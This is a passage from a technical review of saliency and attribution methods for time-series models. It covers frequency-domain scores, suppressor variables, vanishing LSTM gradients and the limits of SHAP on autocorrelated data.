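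The scores oscillate between 0 and 2 percent of the output and average 1 percent per step. The ten highest-scoring steps together account for only 20 percent of the total score.

The Fourier transform rewrites the same 100 values as a sum of waves with 0, 1, 2, ..., 50 cycles, each with its own strength and starting point (phase). In this form the series has only one component, the wave with 5 cycles, which gets the entire score. Deleting it lowers the output from 1 to 0, while setting the ten highest-scoring time steps to zero lowers it only to 0.8.

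This detector fails if the wave starts a quarter of a cycle later. A detector that sums the squared outputs of a cosine template and a sine template responds at any phase. It is not linear, but Integrated Gradients still gives each step a score of $\frac{2}{100}x_n^2$, so changing the phase moves the ripples in the map but does not narrow it.

The ripples in the heatmap also have the wrong frequency, repeating 10 times instead of 5. A Fourier transform of the heatmap would show peaks at 0 and 10 cycles, neither of which is in the recording. Finding the right frequency requires computing scores for the frequencies themselves.

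### Simulated patterns without a location

In *Post-Hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance in Time Series*, Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi (2023) tested saliency methods on series whose class depends on a latent feature, which is a property of the whole series, such as its dominant frequency. They extended the study the same year in *What about the Latent Space?*, which describes ten experiments with one-channel series built from sine waves and noise. In four experiments, the class depended on a waveform that filled a fifth of the series, at the start, in the middle, at the end or at a random position. In the other six, the two classes differed in the frequency, phase or amplitude of the waves, with a simple and a complex version of each.

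The first study used an LSTM and a convolutional network, each with and without saliency-guided training. The extension added a TCN and an LSTM with attention over its inputs. Schröder and colleagues made maps with Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Kernel SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs for many altered copies of a recording.

They judged the maps by eye and by numerical scores, and found that all four methods failed systematically when the pattern was latent. A map could mark a distinctive waveform by highlighting one segment, but users could not interpret the maps for frequency, phase and amplitude. The methods had the same problem with vibration recordings from machine bearings, where engineers know which latent patterns matter.

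Low model accuracy explains at most part of this. The plain LSTM was only 51.6 percent accurate on the phase tasks, so it had learned almost nothing there for the maps to explain. But the convolutional network and the TCN were at least 96 percent accurate on all three latent properties.

These failures may not be miscalculations, though. The cosine example shows that a map can give every step its correct score and still be useless to a reader, who cannot distinguish the two cases by looking at a heatmap. Schröder and colleagues name Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT as candidates for a redesign that scores latent features. Until such a redesign exists, they suggest also showing the user a similar recording from the other class. In their amplitude and phase experiments, such pairs made the difference in the peaks visible.

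### Passing the scores on to frequencies

Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, compute frequency scores for a network trained on ordinary recordings. They convert the recording to frequencies and place an extra layer in front of the network to convert the frequencies back. The network therefore receives the same input as before and needs no retraining. LRP runs backwards through the network as usual, then through the extra layer.

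That layer is an inverse Fourier transform, which only multiplies and adds, so the usual LRP rule applies. If frequency $k$ has strength $r_k$ and phase $\varphi_k$, its score is

$$R_k = \frac{r_k}{\sqrt{N}} \sum_{n} \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi kn}{N} + \varphi_k\right) \frac{R_n}{x_n}$$

The ratio $R_n/x_n$ removes the recording's shape from the time scores and leaves the weight the network gave each step. The frequency scores have the same total as the time scores.

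Vielhaben and colleagues tested explanation methods on series of 2,560 steps, each a sum of waves with random phases. A small fully connected network identified which of four frequencies (5, 16, 32 and 53 cycles) were present with 99.9 percent accuracy. For a series with all four, LRP relevance was almost uniform over time but peaked sharply at the four correct frequencies. On average, 94 percent of the positive relevance fell on the correct frequencies, and 80 percent when the noise was strong. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did equally well because the network was nearly linear. The plain gradient reached only 51 percent, and 46 percent with strong noise.

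Even among frequency maps, the results depended on the choice of coordinates. Cutting the series into ten windows and transforming each separately reduced LRP's share from 94 to 36 percent, because a short window cannot separate neighbouring frequencies.

On recordings of spoken digits, LRP's relevance again looked uniform over time but peaked in the two other maps, one over frequency and one over time and frequency together. Vielhaben and colleagues measured concentration using entropy, which is low when a few cells hold most of the relevance. Entropy was 6.00 for frequency, 6.69 for time and 7.26 for the combined map, so the combined map counted as the least concentrated despite its visible peaks. The researchers suspect that the hard edges of the windows added fringes. Entropy also depends on the number of cells. There are half as many frequencies as time steps, which lowers the entropy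 of a flat map by 0.69 in natural logarithms, equal to the gap between time and frequency.

They also flipped features, either deleting the highest-scored ones or adding them one by one to an empty recording. For LRP, deletion gave the same area under the curve, 0.28, for time and frequency. Adding features, where a higher area is better, gave 0.73 for time and 0.66 for frequency, so the time map scored better although it looks uniform. For Integrated Gradients the order was reversed, with 0.34 for time and 0.60 for frequency. Vielhaben and colleagues warn against ranking coordinate systems this way, because deleting a time step and deleting a frequency produce different kinds of off-manifold input.

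The method is more convincing as a way to find shortcuts. Vielhaben and colleagues added low-pitched noise to every spoken zero in the training data, and the network trained on it classified 98 percent of noisy recordings as zero, whatever digit was spoken. The only visible clue in the time map was some relevance in the silent parts. In the frequency map, the relevance was below 50 Hz, where the noise was.

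### Other transforms and learned masks

Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2026), in *Time series saliency maps*, extend Integrated Gradients to any differentiable transform $T$ that can be undone. With $z = T(x)$ for the recording and $\hat z$ for the transformed baseline, the score of a real-valued component is

$$R_i = (z_i - \hat z_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial (f \circ T^{-1})}{\partial z_i}\big(\hat z + \alpha(z - \hat z)\big)\, d\alpha$$

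Completeness still holds. Kechris and colleagues also derive a version for complex numbers, which the Fourier transform needs, and show that this version is equivalent to a virtual inspection layer on top of Integrated Gradients.

Their clearest test uses a network they built by hand, so they know how it works. One filter passes frequencies below 2.5 Hz and the other passes those above, and the two classes centre on 1 Hz and 4 Hz. The time map highlights steps at regular intervals in both classes. The frequency map gives all the relevance to the 1 Hz or the 4 Hz component, which matches the filters.

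They also examined a network that estimates heart rate from a wrist sensor. Deleting the top 3 percent of frequencies changed the estimate by 66.39 beats per minute on average, compared with 10.13 for the top 3 percent of time steps and 8.53 for random frequencies. This supports the view that frequency describes that network better than time does, but it does not prove the time map wrong. In the cosine example, deleting the top component also changes the output far more than deleting the top steps, although both maps are exact.

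Kechris and colleagues warn that a badly chosen transform can produce clean but misleading maps. This can happen with a detector that outputs the value at the last step. If the recording is the wave with 5 cycles, the frequency map gives that wave the whole score because it supplies the whole value, even though the detector reads only one step. The table compares this detector with the 5-cycle template, using gradient times input.

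| Detector | Recording | Scores over time | Scores over frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-cycle template | Wave with 5 cycles | Whole series | 5 cycles only |
| 5-cycle template | Spike at last step | Last step only | 5 cycles only |
| Last step | Wave with 5 cycles | Last step only | 5 cycles only |
| Last step | Spike at last step | Last step only | All frequencies |

A single peak in the frequency map therefore does not prove that the model detects a rhythm. This doubt applies to Vielhaben and colleagues' study of a heartbeat classifier. For 44.3 percent of the recordings, the highest score fell on frequency zero, which is the recording's mean, and they concluded that the network relied on the mean instead of the shape of the beat. But the mean contributes to the value at every step, so it can also score highly when the network uses only the height of one peak in the signal. An experiment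 could distinguish these explanations by changing the mean without changing that peak, but not by adding a constant to the recordings, which raises both.

*Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (Frehr, Pelayo and colleagues, September 2026) introduces XACT, a method that learns a mask with values between 0 and 1 over a grid of times and frequencies. The training objective keeps the classifier's prediction close to the original while penalising large masks and abrupt changes between neighbouring cells.

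XACT was tested on simulated telephone keypad tones. Each tone consists of two frequencies in one of ten time frames, with up to four irrelevant frequencies elsewhere. On average, 97.0 percent of XACT's two highest-scored time-frequency cells were correct, compared with 93.3 percent for FreqRISE, which averages over 10,000 random masks, and 83.6 percent for LRP with a virtual inspection layer. On a measure over the full ranking of cells, XACT and FreqRISE scored almost the same, at 0.970 and 0.969.

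On real sleep recordings, XACT's maps were more compact than those of the other two methods, but on the same time-frequency grid they also changed the most when Frehr and colleagues added slight noise. The compactness is weak evidence about the classifier because the training objective rewards it.

### The uncertainty-principle test

Rezaei, Halev and Liu (2025), in *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation*, propose a test for whether a time map and a frequency map can describe the same feature. The test relies on the fact that no series can be concentrated in both time and frequency. If a series of length $N$ has $N_t$ nonzero values and $N_f$ nonzero Fourier components, then $N_t N_f \ge N$. For example, a single spike in 100 steps has one nonzero value and 100 nonzero Fourier components, so the product is exactly the minimum of 100.

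Attribution maps seldom contain exact zeros, so Rezaei and colleagues use a version that tolerates small values:

$$N_t N_f \ge N\big(1 - (\epsilon_t + \epsilon_f)\big)^2$$

Here $N_t$ and $N_f$ count only the largest scores. After each map is scaled so that its squared scores sum to 1, $\epsilon_t$ and $\epsilon_f$ are the square roots of the sums of the squared scores left out. The frequency map comes from a wrapper that *Explanation Space* (Rezaei and Liu, 2024) introduced to let any attribution method work through an inverse transform. If at least one choice of cut-offs violates the inequality, the two maps are too narrow to be transforms of each other; otherwise, the test is inconclusive.

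LIME's explanations violated the inequality for 64 to 100 percent of recordings in every combination of network and dataset. The software limits LIME to a small number of features, so it picks out only a few steps of a wave that fills the whole series. In an example from Rezaei and colleagues, averaging 100 runs with different random seeds recovered the full wave and removed the violation. LIME's explanations here are too narrow, and they are also unstable because each run picks different steps.

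The plain gradient never violated the inequality. By the chain rule, the gradient over frequency is a Fourier transform of the gradient over time, apart from a sign convention, so the inequality has to hold. This is a more direct explanation than the one Rezaei and colleagues suspect, which is that the plain gradient has no baseline.

DeepLIFT, Gradient SHAP, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion violated the inequality for anywhere from none of the recordings to most or all of them, depending on the network and the data. On San Francisco road traffic data, Integrated Gradients violated it for 79 percent of recordings with a fully connected network and for none with a TCN.

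Rezaei and colleagues conclude that a violation means the maps highlight different features, and that users should see both. That advice is sound, but a violation does not show that the model uses two features. The last-step detector violates the inequality on the 5-cycle wave even though it uses only one cell. High violation rates occurred mostly in forecasting, where the data are often seasonal and the last value is a good first guess. Rezaei and colleagues interpret some of these maps as evidence that the network uses both the last step and a seasonal pattern, but a network that only copied the last value could produce the same pair of maps.

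### Telling a correct broad map from an error

If a network responds to a rhythm that runs through the whole series, a map that covers the whole series is correct. The four-frequency network and the hand-built filters are convincing examples, because the task or the construction determines what the network has to use. Maps for different rhythms can still look much alike, and the user then needs the frequency scores to distinguish the predictions.

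If a signal is defined by its frequency, that can explain why a map highlights many time steps, but not why it highlights many channels. The Fourier transform is applied to each channel separately, so a channel that the network ignores should score zero in both maps. The highlighted columns in the 2020 benchmark must therefore have another cause.

For a single broad map, a reader can start by computing the scores over frequency. If they are concentrated, the reader can filter out the highlighted frequency and compare the effect with that of removing other components of similar strength. A large difference shows that the frequency matters to the output, though the last-step detector would also pass this check. Replacing short stretches of the recording one at a time distinguishes that detector from a rhythm detector, because its output changes only when the last step changes, while a rhythm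 detector's output falls slightly with every stretch. The plain gradient also distinguishes the two. For any recording, it is a wave over the whole series for the template and is confined to a single cell for the last-step detector.

If the scores are broad over both time and frequency, the pattern may be a brief burst that needs a time-frequency grid, or the network may use most of the input. The method may also spread its scores for reasons unrelated to the network, and changing coordinates cannot rule that out.

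## What mathematics shows about gradients and relevance propagation

For a simple enough model, algebra gives both the best possible classifier and the map that an attribution method produces for it. If the map highlights uninformative cells, the algebra also shows why. Two such calculations matter for time series. The first shows that the gradient of an LSTM shrinks towards the start of the recording. The second shows that the best linear classifier for data with correlated noise relies on cells that contain no information about the class.

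### Fading saliency in an LSTM

An LSTM keeps a memory $c_t$ and updates it at every time step. For a single memory unit,

$$c_t = f_t\, c_{t-1} + i_t\, \tilde c_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \tanh(c_t)$$

The new content $\tilde c_t$ comes from the current input $x_t$ and the previous output $h_{t-1}$. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory remains, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much new content enters, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the memory reaches the output $h_t$.

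The class score depends on the last output, $h_T$. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, apply the chain rule to get the gradient for an earlier input:

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial h_T} \left( \prod_{k=t+1}^{T} \frac{\partial h_k}{\partial h_{k-1}} \right) \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}$$

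The gradient with respect to $x_t$ contains a product with one factor for every step between $x_t$ and the end of the recording. Most terms in each factor contain recurrent weights, and they shrink toward zero over long distances if the largest eigenvalue of the weight matrix is below 1. The remaining gradient depends mainly on the forget gate. Over 50 steps, a constant forget gate of 0.9 shrinks the gradient to $0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$ of its size, while a constant gate of 0.99 leaves about 0.61.

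Ismail and colleagues approximate each factor by $o_k (1 - \tanh^2 c_k) f_k$, which makes the fading look faster than it is. The memory passes from step to step without going through the output gate or the tanh. On this direct path, both appear only once, at the end:

$$\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial c_t} \approx o_T (1 - \tanh^2 c_T) \prod_{k=t+1}^{T} f_k$$

LRP behaves a little differently. If the memory starts empty, unrolling the update gives

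$$c_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( \prod_{k=t+1}^{T} f_k \right) i_t\, \tilde c_t$$

If LRP treats the gates as fixed weights, it divides the relevance of $c_T$ in proportion to the terms of this sum. Suppose every forget gate is 0.9. If every step adds the same amount, the step 50 places before the end gets 0.005 times the relevance of the last step. But if no later step adds anything, that early step gets all the relevance, even though its gradient still shrinks to 0.005 of its original size.

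A vanishing gradient does not prove that the network's output no longer depends on the input. For example, suppose a single recurrent unit without gates, $h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1} + x_t)$, starts at zero, receives an input of 1 or −1 at the first step and receives only zeros afterwards. Its output settles at about 0.96 or −0.96, preserving the sign of the first input indefinitely. Near these values, each step multiplies the gradient by about 0.17, so after 50 steps it is practically zero. The plain gradient is correct, because a tiny change to the first input has no lasting effect. Occlusion would reveal the dependence, since replacing the first input with zero changes the output from 0.96 to 0. Integrated Gradients would also reveal it in theory, but the output changes so steeply near the zero baseline that 50 evenly spaced points would give an inaccurate estimate.

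### Input-cell attention and the box experiments

Ismail and colleagues' repair, input-cell attention, gives the LSTM direct access to earlier inputs. At step $t$, a small network looks at all inputs so far, $X_t = [x_1, \dots, x_t]$, and passes weighted averages of them to the LSTM:

$$A_t = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_2 \tanh(W_1 X_t^{\top})\big), \qquad M_t = A_t X_t$$

Each row of $A_t$ contains one weight per time step, and each row sums to 1. The gradient can now reach any input through these weights instead of through a long chain of forget gates. Like saliency-guided training, the repair cannot be used to explain a network already in use.

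It may also favour rectangular signals, because all channels at a time step share the same weight. If the last step dominates and the gradient through the attention weights is small, every column of the map has the same channel profile at a different strength.

To test the repair, Ismail and colleagues planted boxes as in their later benchmark, using Gaussian noise and grids of 100 channels and 100 steps. The box covered steps 0 to 30 (Earlier Box), 30 to 70 (Middle Box) or 70 to 100 (Latter Box). They also tested LSTMs that combine the outputs of all time steps, either by taking the maximum or by weighting them (self-attention). They scored the maps by weighted Jaccard similarity, where 1 means perfect agreement.

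| Network | Earlier Box: map score | Earlier Box: accuracy | Middle Box: map score | Middle Box: accuracy | Latter Box: map score | Latter Box: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.000 | 53.4% | 0.000 | 98.6% | 0.019 | 100.0% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 0.000 | 50.7% | 0.000 | 53.2% | 0.013 | 100.0% |
| LSTM, maximum over steps | 0.002 | 99.9% | 0.001 | 100.0% | 0.002 | 100.0% |
| LSTM with self-attention | 0.048 | 100.0% | 0.048 | 100.0% | 0.045 | 100.0% |
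| LSTM with input-cell attention | 0.103 | 100.0% | 0.124 | 100.0% | 0.110 | 100.0% |

The LSTM's result on Earlier Box is weak evidence about attribution. With two classes, 53.4 percent accuracy is close to guessing, so the network had barely learned to use the box, and an empty map may be faithful. Middle Box provides stronger evidence. The noise outside the box is unrelated to the class, so a network with 98.6 percent accuracy must be using the box, yet the example map marks only the last few time steps.

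The scores themselves are hard to interpret. Ismail and colleagues define them as

$$J = \frac{\sum_i \min(|x_i|, R_i)}{\sum_i \max(|x_i|, R_i)}$$

This measure compares the map with the noisy recording instead of with the box. If the box covered a tenth of the grid, an ideal map with 1 inside the box and 0 outside would score only about 0.09. The scores of 0.10 to 0.12 for input-cell attention could therefore be excellent or mediocre, depending on the size of the box.

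The formula also depends on the overall size of the gradients, so a map that picks out the box perfectly, but with values of 0.001, scores almost zero. This might explain why the LSTM that takes the maximum over steps has map scores of only 0.001 to 0.002, even though it is almost always right and its gradient has a direct route to the earlier steps.

Ismail and colleagues' experiment on brain scans does not use this score. Each recording covered 360 brain regions, with 38 time steps of one of two tasks followed by 10 of rest. A network trained only on the rest periods could not tell the two tasks apart. Yet more than 70 percent of the cells in the top tenth of the LSTM's saliency map came from the rest period. Removing this top tenth lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2 percent. Removing the cells that ranked highest with input-cell attention lowered it by 6 percent, so the LSTM relied on cells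 that its own map had ranked lower.

In their 2021 study, Ismail and colleagues found that input-cell attention also helped on the ten layouts of the later benchmark. It raised the LSTM's precision from below that of random scores to 0.060 above it with the plain gradient and 0.188 above it with Integrated Gradients. When they repeated the box experiment, saliency-guided training removed the ordinary LSTM's bias towards late steps. Even with this training, the ordinary LSTM's precision on the ten layouts stayed below chance, so fading is unlikely to be its only problem.

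### Noise shared between two channels

Suppressor variables, which help a classifier only by cancelling noise, may also occur in real recordings. In the brain scans, for example, the rest period might show a person's usual level of activity, which the network could subtract from the activity during the task.

The simplest case has two channels at a single time step. The class $y$ is 1 or −1, and only channel 1 contains it:

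$$x_1 = y + n_1, \qquad x_2 = n_2$$

Both noise terms have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8, as might happen when two sensors pick up the same interference. For Gaussian noise with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$ in both classes, the best classifier is linear. Its weights are the inverse of that matrix times the difference between the class means:

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-) = \frac{1}{0.36} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.8 \\ -0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

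The classifier subtracts 0.8 times channel 2 from channel 1, which leaves the signal intact and reduces the noise variance from 1 to 0.36. Its accuracy is 95 percent, compared with 84 percent for channel 1 alone and chance level for channel 2 alone. The gradient is (1, −0.8) for every recording. LRP with a negligible epsilon multiplies these weights by the channel values, so a recording with $x_1 = 1.5$ and $x_2 = 1$ gets the scores 1.5 and −0.8. Both methods give a nonzero score to channel 2, although it has no relation to the class.

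Channel 2 is a suppressor variable. *cc-Shapley* (2026) describes the same effect in causal terms as collider bias. The class and the noise both influence channel 1, so channel 2 becomes informative about the class once the value of channel 1 is known. For example, if channel 1 is 0, a high value in channel 2 suggests that the noise in channel 1 is also high and that the class is therefore −1.

A suppressor can even get the highest score. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. With a correlation of −0.8 and noise variances of 1 and 0.15, the uninformative channel has more than twice the weight of the informative one.

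### Which methods credit the suppressor

Wilming and colleagues derived the scores of many methods for this kind of two-channel problem. They treat a score as acceptable only if the input is statistically associated with the class. For the example with a correlation of 0.8, their analysis gives these results:

| Method | What it measures | Score for channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, LIME | Slope of the output | Proportional to −0.8 |
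| LRP, Integrated Gradients, marginal SHAP (baseline or mean of zero) | Slope times value | $-0.8\,x_2$ |
| Conditional SHAP | Average contribution, with gaps filled in consistently | Generally nonzero, depends on both channels |
| Permutation importance | Increase in error after shuffling a channel | Positive |
| Pattern | Covariance of a channel with the output | 0 |
| PatternAttribution | Slope times that covariance | 0 |
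| FIRM | How much the expected output varies with a channel | 0 |

Their printed formula for Integrated Gradients is quadratic in the input, but the definition gives $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$ for a linear model. The conclusion still holds, because the suppressor gets a nonzero score unless its value equals the baseline.

The methods that assign zero to channel 2 relate the output to one channel at a time. In this model, the covariance of the output with channel 2 is $0.8 - 0.8 \times 1 = 0$, so any such comparison gives zero. Wilming and colleagues attribute the zeros to the methods' use of correlations in the training data, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because conditional SHAP uses these correlations too and doesn't give zero.

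*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect on 100 datasets of 8-by-8 images. The class signal was in the upper and lower left corners, and a strong noise pattern was in the upper left and upper right. Even when classification was almost perfect, LRP and LIME highlighted the upper right corner, which had no relation to the class. LRP scored it well above the lower left corner, which contained the signal without that noise pattern.

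LIME and permutation importance stayed near 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking of the pixels. LRP did moderately well, while Pattern and PatternAttribution came close to 1. PatternAttribution avoids the suppressor, but its maps are broad in another way, because they look alike for different predictions. Its maps for single images closely matched its average map and barely resembled the images they were supposed to explain.

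Another possible fix is whitening, which removes the correlations between inputs before training. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) studies it on images and on a two-channel problem. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, the result depends on the kind of whitening. If the new inputs are $z_1 = (x_1 - 0.8x_2)/0.6$ and $z_2 = x_2$, the best classifier uses only $z_1$, and $z_2$ scores zero. However, $z_1$ still contains channel 2, because the subtraction now happens during whitening, where the scores don't show it. Symmetric whitening mixes both channels into both new inputs, and the second input gets half the weight of the first, with the opposite sign.

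### Noise that carries over in time

In autocorrelated noise, the steps on both sides of a signal can act as suppressors. Consider one channel with the first-order autoregressive noise of the 2020 benchmark, which carries over 0.9 of each value to the next step. The class adds or subtracts 1 at a single step in the interior of the series. This example is worked here from the standard inverse covariance matrix of such noise, which has 1.81 on the diagonal (except at the two ends), −0.9 directly beside it and 0 everywhere else. The best weights on the informative step and its two neighbours are therefore

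$$(w_{t-1},\, w_t,\, w_{t+1}) \propto (-0.9,\ 1.81,\ -0.9)$$

All other weights are zero. The classifier estimates the noise at the informative step from the steps on either side and subtracts it, which raises accuracy from 67 to 91 percent. A correct gradient map covers all three steps, and half of its total absolute score falls on the two steps without class information, so precision is only about 0.5 even with a perfect model and an exact gradient.

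If the signal covers a block of steps, the same matrix gives a weight of 0.91 to the first and last steps of the block, −0.9 to the steps just outside it and 0.01 to every step in between. For a block of ten steps, the eight in the middle together get about 2 percent of the total absolute score. A correct map would show the edges of the block and leave the inside almost blank, but the benchmark's answer key would still label the whole block as informative.

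First-order noise can widen a map by only one step on each side, and noise that depends directly on the last $p$ values can widen it by $p$ steps. This explains a margin around a short signal, but not a map that covers a long recording, unless the noise has a very long memory.

The effect can spread further across channels. Suppose 50 channels have noise with variance 1, every pair has a correlation of 0.8, and only one channel contains the signal. The best weights are proportional to 39.4 for the informative channel and −0.8 for each of the other 49. Together, the uninformative channels get half of the total absolute score, but each one gets only about 2 percent as much as the informative channel. Shared noise can therefore faintly highlight every channel, but it cannot explain the strongly highlighted columns of the 2020 benchmark, where Ismail and colleagues drew the noise for each channel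 independently.

### Whether the scores are wrong

These maps localise badly but are faithful, because the classifier uses the suppressor. In the two-channel example, accuracy drops from 95 to 84 percent if channel 2 fails and reads zero, and to 78 percent if it delivers unrelated noise. An engineer who maintains the sensors needs to know that the classifier depends on channel 2.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, question what it means for a model to use an input. In one of their examples, $x_1 = y - x_2$, and the best classifier adds the two inputs to recover $y$. Editing only $x_2$ in the stored data changes the output, but when $x_2$ changes in the real world, $x_1$ changes by the opposite amount and the output stays the same. The gradient describes the effect of the edit, while a doctor or scientist usually wants to know about the effect of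 the real change.

Haufe and colleagues describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a good model may use age to correct the reading. A doctor who sees age highlighted could wrongly conclude that it affects the risk. Deletion tests do not reveal this mistake, because removing a suppressor such as age also makes the predictions worse.

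*Feature salience* (2026) points out that attribution alone cannot distinguish a suppressor from a shortcut. For example, a watermark in an image may get a high score because it reveals the class (a shortcut) or because the model uses it to remove unwanted variation (a suppressor). Wilming and colleagues, in their study of 8-by-8 images, suggest combining an ordinary attribution map with a test of which inputs are associated with the class. An input that the map highlights but that shows no association in the test may be a suppressor. This method is useful for linear problems but fails when the information lies in a combination of inputs.

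### From linear models to deep networks

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give a nonlinear example with three inputs:

$$x_1 = s_1 + d, \qquad x_2 = s_2 - d, \qquad x_3 = d, \qquad y = \mathrm{sign}(s_1 s_2)$$

The signals $s_1$ and $s_2$ and the noise $d$ are independent. The best classifier takes the sign of $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$, so it uses $x_3$ to remove the noise from the other two inputs. The gradient of this product is $(s_2,\ s_1,\ s_1 - s_2)$. If both signals are 1, the suppressor $x_3$ gets a score of 0. If they are 1 and −1, it gets a score of 2, which is twice the magnitude of each of the other scores. The suppressor's score therefore changes from one recording to the next, unlike in a linear model.

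The example also exposes a weakness in the rule that an important input must be associated with the class. The class depends on whether two signals have the same sign, so none of the three inputs is associated with it on its own. The rule would reject all three, including the two that contain the signals.

Gjølbye and colleagues propose PatternLocal, which applies the idea behind Pattern to recordings near the one in question. It fits a linear model to the network's local behaviour, then measures how each input varies with that model's output. In the three-input example, they calculate a score of zero for the suppressor, but they use the covariances of the whole dataset. In a very small neighbourhood, the weighting makes the inputs almost uncorrelated and equally variable, so PatternLocal returns nearly the same scores as the gradient, including a nonzero score for $x_3$. The neighbourhood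 must be wide enough to contain the shared noise but narrow enough to describe the network locally.

In tests on 64-by-64 images with trained networks, PatternLocal beat the other attribution methods on the nonlinear tasks. When shapes moved and rotated in correlated noise, however, simple edge-detection filters did as well or better. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned every method's settings on validation images with known answers, which users of real recordings don't have. PatternLocal needs examples that line up, which may be a problem for recordings where the same event occurs at different times.

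The linear results leave most of the complaints about deep networks unexplained. A linear model has the same gradient for every recording, so these results cannot show why a small change to the input alters a map. They also describe the best classifier, whereas a trained network may have learned to cancel only part of the noise, or none of it. They cannot explain why an image network and a TCN produced such different maps from the same grids in 2020, since the noise and the opportunity to cancel it were the same for both. Wilming and colleagues think solutions for the linear case are unlikely to carry over to nonlinear problems in general.

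The 2020 benchmark could help measure how much noise cancelling matters, because it contains the same layouts with independent and autoregressive noise. If a network's maps have halos or bright edges along the time axis only when the noise is autoregressive, cancelling is the likely cause. Any breadth that also appears with independent noise must have another cause.

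## What mathematics and exact benchmarks show about SHAP

When SHAP removes values from an autocorrelated time series, the remaining values often determine the missing ones almost exactly. The user must therefore decide whether to give the model combinations of values that never occur in the data, and this decision can change the scores completely. A two-step series is enough to show why.

### Two models that never disagree

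Suppose the second value of a series is always half the first, and both values average zero. The recording to explain has $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$. Consider two models:

$$f_1 = x_2, \qquad f_3 = x_2 + 0.5\,(x_2 - 0.5\,x_1)$$

The bracket is zero for every real recording, so the models always give the same output, which is 1 here.

Marginal SHAP replaces a missing value with its mean of zero, whatever the other value is. In $f_1$, removing $x_1$ changes nothing and removing $x_2$ lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the scores are (0, 1). Multiplying out the other model gives $f_3 = 1.5x_2 - 0.25x_1$, so its scores are (−0.5, 1.5). The two models' scores differ because marginal SHAP also runs them on pairs such as (2, 0), which never occur and for which their outputs differ.

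Conditional SHAP fills the gap consistently. If $x_1 = 2$ is present, the missing $x_2$ must be 1, and the other way round. For both models this gives

$$v(\varnothing) = 0, \qquad v(\{1\}) = v(\{2\}) = v(\{1,2\}) = 1$$

Whichever step comes first in an order adds 1, and the other adds nothing. Each step comes first in half of the orders, so both models get the scores (0.5, 0.5), even though $f_1$ never uses $x_1$.

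The same argument works for $k$ steps that determine each other perfectly. The first one added supplies the whole output, so each gets $1/k$ of it. With 100 such steps, each gets 1 percent, even if the network uses only one of them. Two networks that use different steps would get the same map.

Ordinary autocorrelation spreads the scores less far. Suppose each value carries over 0.9 of the last one, as in the autoregressive noise of the 2020 benchmark, and a network outputs the final value of a long series. A value $i$ steps before the end explains a share $0.81^i$ of the output's variance. Sharing this variance out by the Shapley formula gives the step $j$ places before the end

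$$\sum_{i \ge j} \frac{0.81^i - 0.81^{i+1}}{i+1}$$

The final step gets 39 percent of the credit, the step before it 20 percent and the one before that 12 percent. Ten steps before the end, the share is below 1 percent. In total, 61 percent of the credit goes to steps that the network does not use.

No choice of fill-in avoids the dilemma. The model $g = 0.5x_1$ also agrees with $f_1$ on all real data. If scores may depend only on a model's outputs on real data, $f_1$ and $g$ must get the same scores. If a value that the formula ignores must also score zero, $x_1$ scores zero for $f_1$ and $x_2$ scores zero for $g$. Together, these rules make the scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ zero for both models, although the two scores must add up to 1.

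In 2020, Chen and colleagues described the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP as one between being true to the model and being true to the data. An engineer who wants to know what happens if a sensor fails needs marginal SHAP, because a failed sensor produces the kind of off-manifold inputs that marginal SHAP tests. A scientist who wants to know where a recording contains the relevant information needs conditional SHAP, but the map will be broad if many time steps contain that information.

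### A general claim about autocorrelation

The preprint *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026), from July, argues that most attribution methods break down on autocorrelated data. It deals with forecasting and sets two conditions for a good score:

1. On-manifold evaluation: two models that agree on all inputs that can occur must get the same scores.
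2. Conditional separation: an input must score zero if, once all other inputs are known, it tells us nothing more about the model's output.

It tests them on three models. Two have the form of $f_1$ and $f_3$ above, and the third, $f_2 = \beta x_2 + \gamma x_1$, really uses the first step. The second value is a fraction $\delta$ of the first, with added noise for $f_1$ and $f_2$ but not for $f_3$. The gradients in the table match $\gamma = \delta = 0.5$, as in the worked example. According to the preprint, the first step should score zero under $f_1$ and $f_3$ but not under $f_2$.

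| Method | First step under $f_1$ (should be 0) | Under $f_2$ (should exceed 0) | Under $f_3$ (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Plain gradient, SmoothGrad | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| FIT, WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
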